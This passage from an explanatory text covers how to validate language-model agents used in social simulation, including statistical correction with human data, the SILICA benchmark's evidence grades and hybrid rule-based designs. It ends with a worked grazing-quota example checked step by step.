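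*corrected estimate = 50 + λ × (60 − 58)*.

With λ = 1 the estimate is again 52%, and with λ = 0 the researchers ignore the model and report 50%. Both methods assume that the sample represents the population and that the model did not train on the sampled answers, but they do not require the model to be accurate. They remove bias only on average over many possible samples, so a single estimate can still be wrong.

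The benefit is a more precise estimate from the same number of people. If the model's predictions correlate with people's answers at r, and simulated answers are plentiful, n people give about as much precision as

*n ÷ (1 − r²)*

people would without the model. With r = 0.35, the 200 herders are worth about 228, and with r = 0.7 about 392. Gains so far have been closer to the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones in a study of moral dilemmas was worth at most 1,275 extra people's decisions. In two social surveys with 100 human answers each, the gain was up to 14%.

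The correction also needs human data from the situation being predicted. The 8 points are the model's error on one question, in one district, at one time. Suppose the quota takes effect, the herders resent it and support falls to 30%, while the model still predicts 60%. Subtracting the old 8 points gives 52%, which is 22 points too high. Nobody can measure the new error until some herders have lived under the quota. Researchers could ask herders beforehand what they would do, but the answers would only correct the model's prediction of what herders say, and herders may act differently.

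When a result depends on how people interact, such as how much grass is left, a whole village provides only one observation. Estimating the model's typical error would therefore require several villages that had tried the quota.

### SILICA's grades of evidence

SILICA, the benchmark of small open models playing classic experiments, grades individual findings instead of whole models. Bin Tareaf defines three grades:

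- An exploratory finding appears in at least one model under the ordinary setup.
- A robust finding also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the altered setups, in at least three families of models, and doesn't reverse when the payoffs change.
- A transferable finding also matches human data within a margin, and the agents' records are consistent with the process seen in people.

No finding was transferable, and all but one were exploratory. The one robust finding was that groups form naming conventions, which met the standard in three model families, the minimum required. Agents settled on a name between two and 28 times faster than in a classic simulation of the naming game, so the process may differ from the human one.

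The lowest grade is easy to meet, because the twelve models' cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 100% and a researcher could find an exploratory result in favour of almost any level of cooperation. For the second grade, Bin Tareaf counts it in the naming-game finding's favour that the finding didn't reverse when the payoffs were changed to reward agents for choosing different names. But if agents still agreed on a name when they earned more by disagreeing, they were ignoring the incentive, which is a poor sign for anyone who wants to simulate a new rule.

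The grades were also not part of the analysis plan that Bin Tareaf published before the experiments. Still, the highest grade is a useful standard for policy forecasts, because it requires both the right result and evidence of the right process. Bin Tareaf concludes that these agents can suggest hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but can't predict how it develops or estimate an institution's effect. SILICA's punishment experiment, in which several models contributed less, supports the second part of that conclusion.

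### Rules for the world and a model for decisions

Some simulation errors come from the simulated world rather than the people in it. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that laws, prices, enforcement and recommendation algorithms can shape a group's behaviour more than its conversations do. A simulation that consists only of conversations contains no inspections, for example, so it cannot directly represent a policy that doubles them. The modeller can add a sentence about inspections to the prompt, but the result depends on how the language model interprets that sentence.

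A hybrid design puts such things in ordinary code and leaves only certain decisions to the language model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes one in which models decide how to allocate investment and funding and what to regulate, while fixed rules control the market, the scoring and every change to the simulated world. An agent there can't spend money it doesn't have, just as the software in *Emergence World* blocked Genome's payment.

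However, the code can't make the decisions realistic. Suppose keeping one animal above the quota earns a herder €30 a season, the fine is €200 and the chance of an inspection is 10%. The expected fine is €20, so a herder who cares only about money keeps the animal. A real herder might sell it because he thinks the quota is fair or because his neighbours would notice the extra animal. The software can apply the fine correctly while the simulated herder is far greedier or far more obedient than a real one.

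Anyone building a hybrid must also decide which choices to leave to the model, and Zeng and colleagues point out that this decision is hard to justify. The comparison with fixed probabilities can help, because a model whose choices don't affect the outcome only adds expense.

Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, take the language model out of the running simulation altogether. It writes explicit rules beforehand, which a researcher can inspect, change or reject. They tested this on Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move if too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. The language model wrote a similar rule, with one addition:

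*move if α × (share of similar neighbours) + (1 − α) × (share of empty places nearby) < preference for similar neighbours*.

The simulated population separated into clusters, much as in Schelling's version. Tang and Törnberg acknowledge that the model may have reproduced his work from its training data, so this is weak evidence that it can find good rules for unfamiliar situations. But the example does show the advantage of a written rule, which is that a reader can inspect the formula and question it. In this one, having more empty places nearby makes a person less likely to move, although one might expect the opposite.

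### A grazing quota, checked step by step

Suppose sixty herding households keep 720 animals on a shared pasture that can feed 640. Their council proposes a quota of ten animals per household and wants to know how many animals will be left after one season. If everyone obeyed, there would be at most 600, which is 40 below the pasture's limit, so the council decides in advance that a forecast is useless if it could be wrong by more than 40.

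The council should first consider whether it needs a simulation. If it only wants to know who supports the quota, it can ask all sixty households, which is cheaper and more reliable than simulation or statistical correction. A simulation might help show how households react to one another, for example when a neighbour cheats and nobody fines him.

The researchers then write the fixed parts of the world in code, including herd sizes, sales, inspections and fines. They put a survey of the local grasses in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to rely on its training data for them. Before adding any language agents, they run two simple tests. If every simulated household obeys, no herd should exceed ten animals, and if nobody buys or sells, the total should stay at 720. Any other result means the code has a mistake.

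The researchers build the agents from interviews with every household about earlier decisions that resemble this one. During the last drought, the council asked each household to sell two animals. Its records show that 42 households sold two, ten sold one and eight sold none, for a total of 94 animals. The researchers simulate that drought after removing every mention of it from the interviews. The council's records were never published, so the model can't have learned the result in training.

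If 47 simulated households sell two animals each and 13 sell none, the total is again 94, but no household sells just one. The researchers also compare households by herd size. If most of the real refusals came from households with large herds and most of the simulated ones from households with small herds, the simulation would be a poor guide to a quota that mainly affects large herds. Even a perfect match would be only partial evidence, because the request in the drought was voluntary and temporary, while the quota is compulsory and permanent.

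Next, the researchers simulate the quota many times and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of the personas and the order of the options. They also try a second language model. Suppose the forecast is 610 animals when the personas are paragraphs and 690 when they are tables. The forecasts differ by 80, which is twice the error the council can accept, and they fall on either side of the pasture's limit. The researchers should report that the simulation can't answer the council's question.

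The researchers may still learn something from the runs. Suppose that in many runs with 690 animals, households stop obeying the quota after they see a large herd go unpunished. This is a hypothesis about real herders, and it suggests that the council might publish inspection results. The researchers can ask households about it, then test it in several villages willing to try the quota. They choose at random which villages publish inspection results, and write down the simulation's prediction for each village before the season starts.

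At the end of the season, the researchers count the animals. If publishing the results made no difference, they can drop the hypothesis, even if the effect appeared often in the simulation. If herds shrank more in the villages that published, the council has evidence from real people for its decision. The researchers can also compare the predicted and actual counts in each village. The differences are their first measurements of the simulation's error under the quota, and they can use them to correct forecasts for similar villages.
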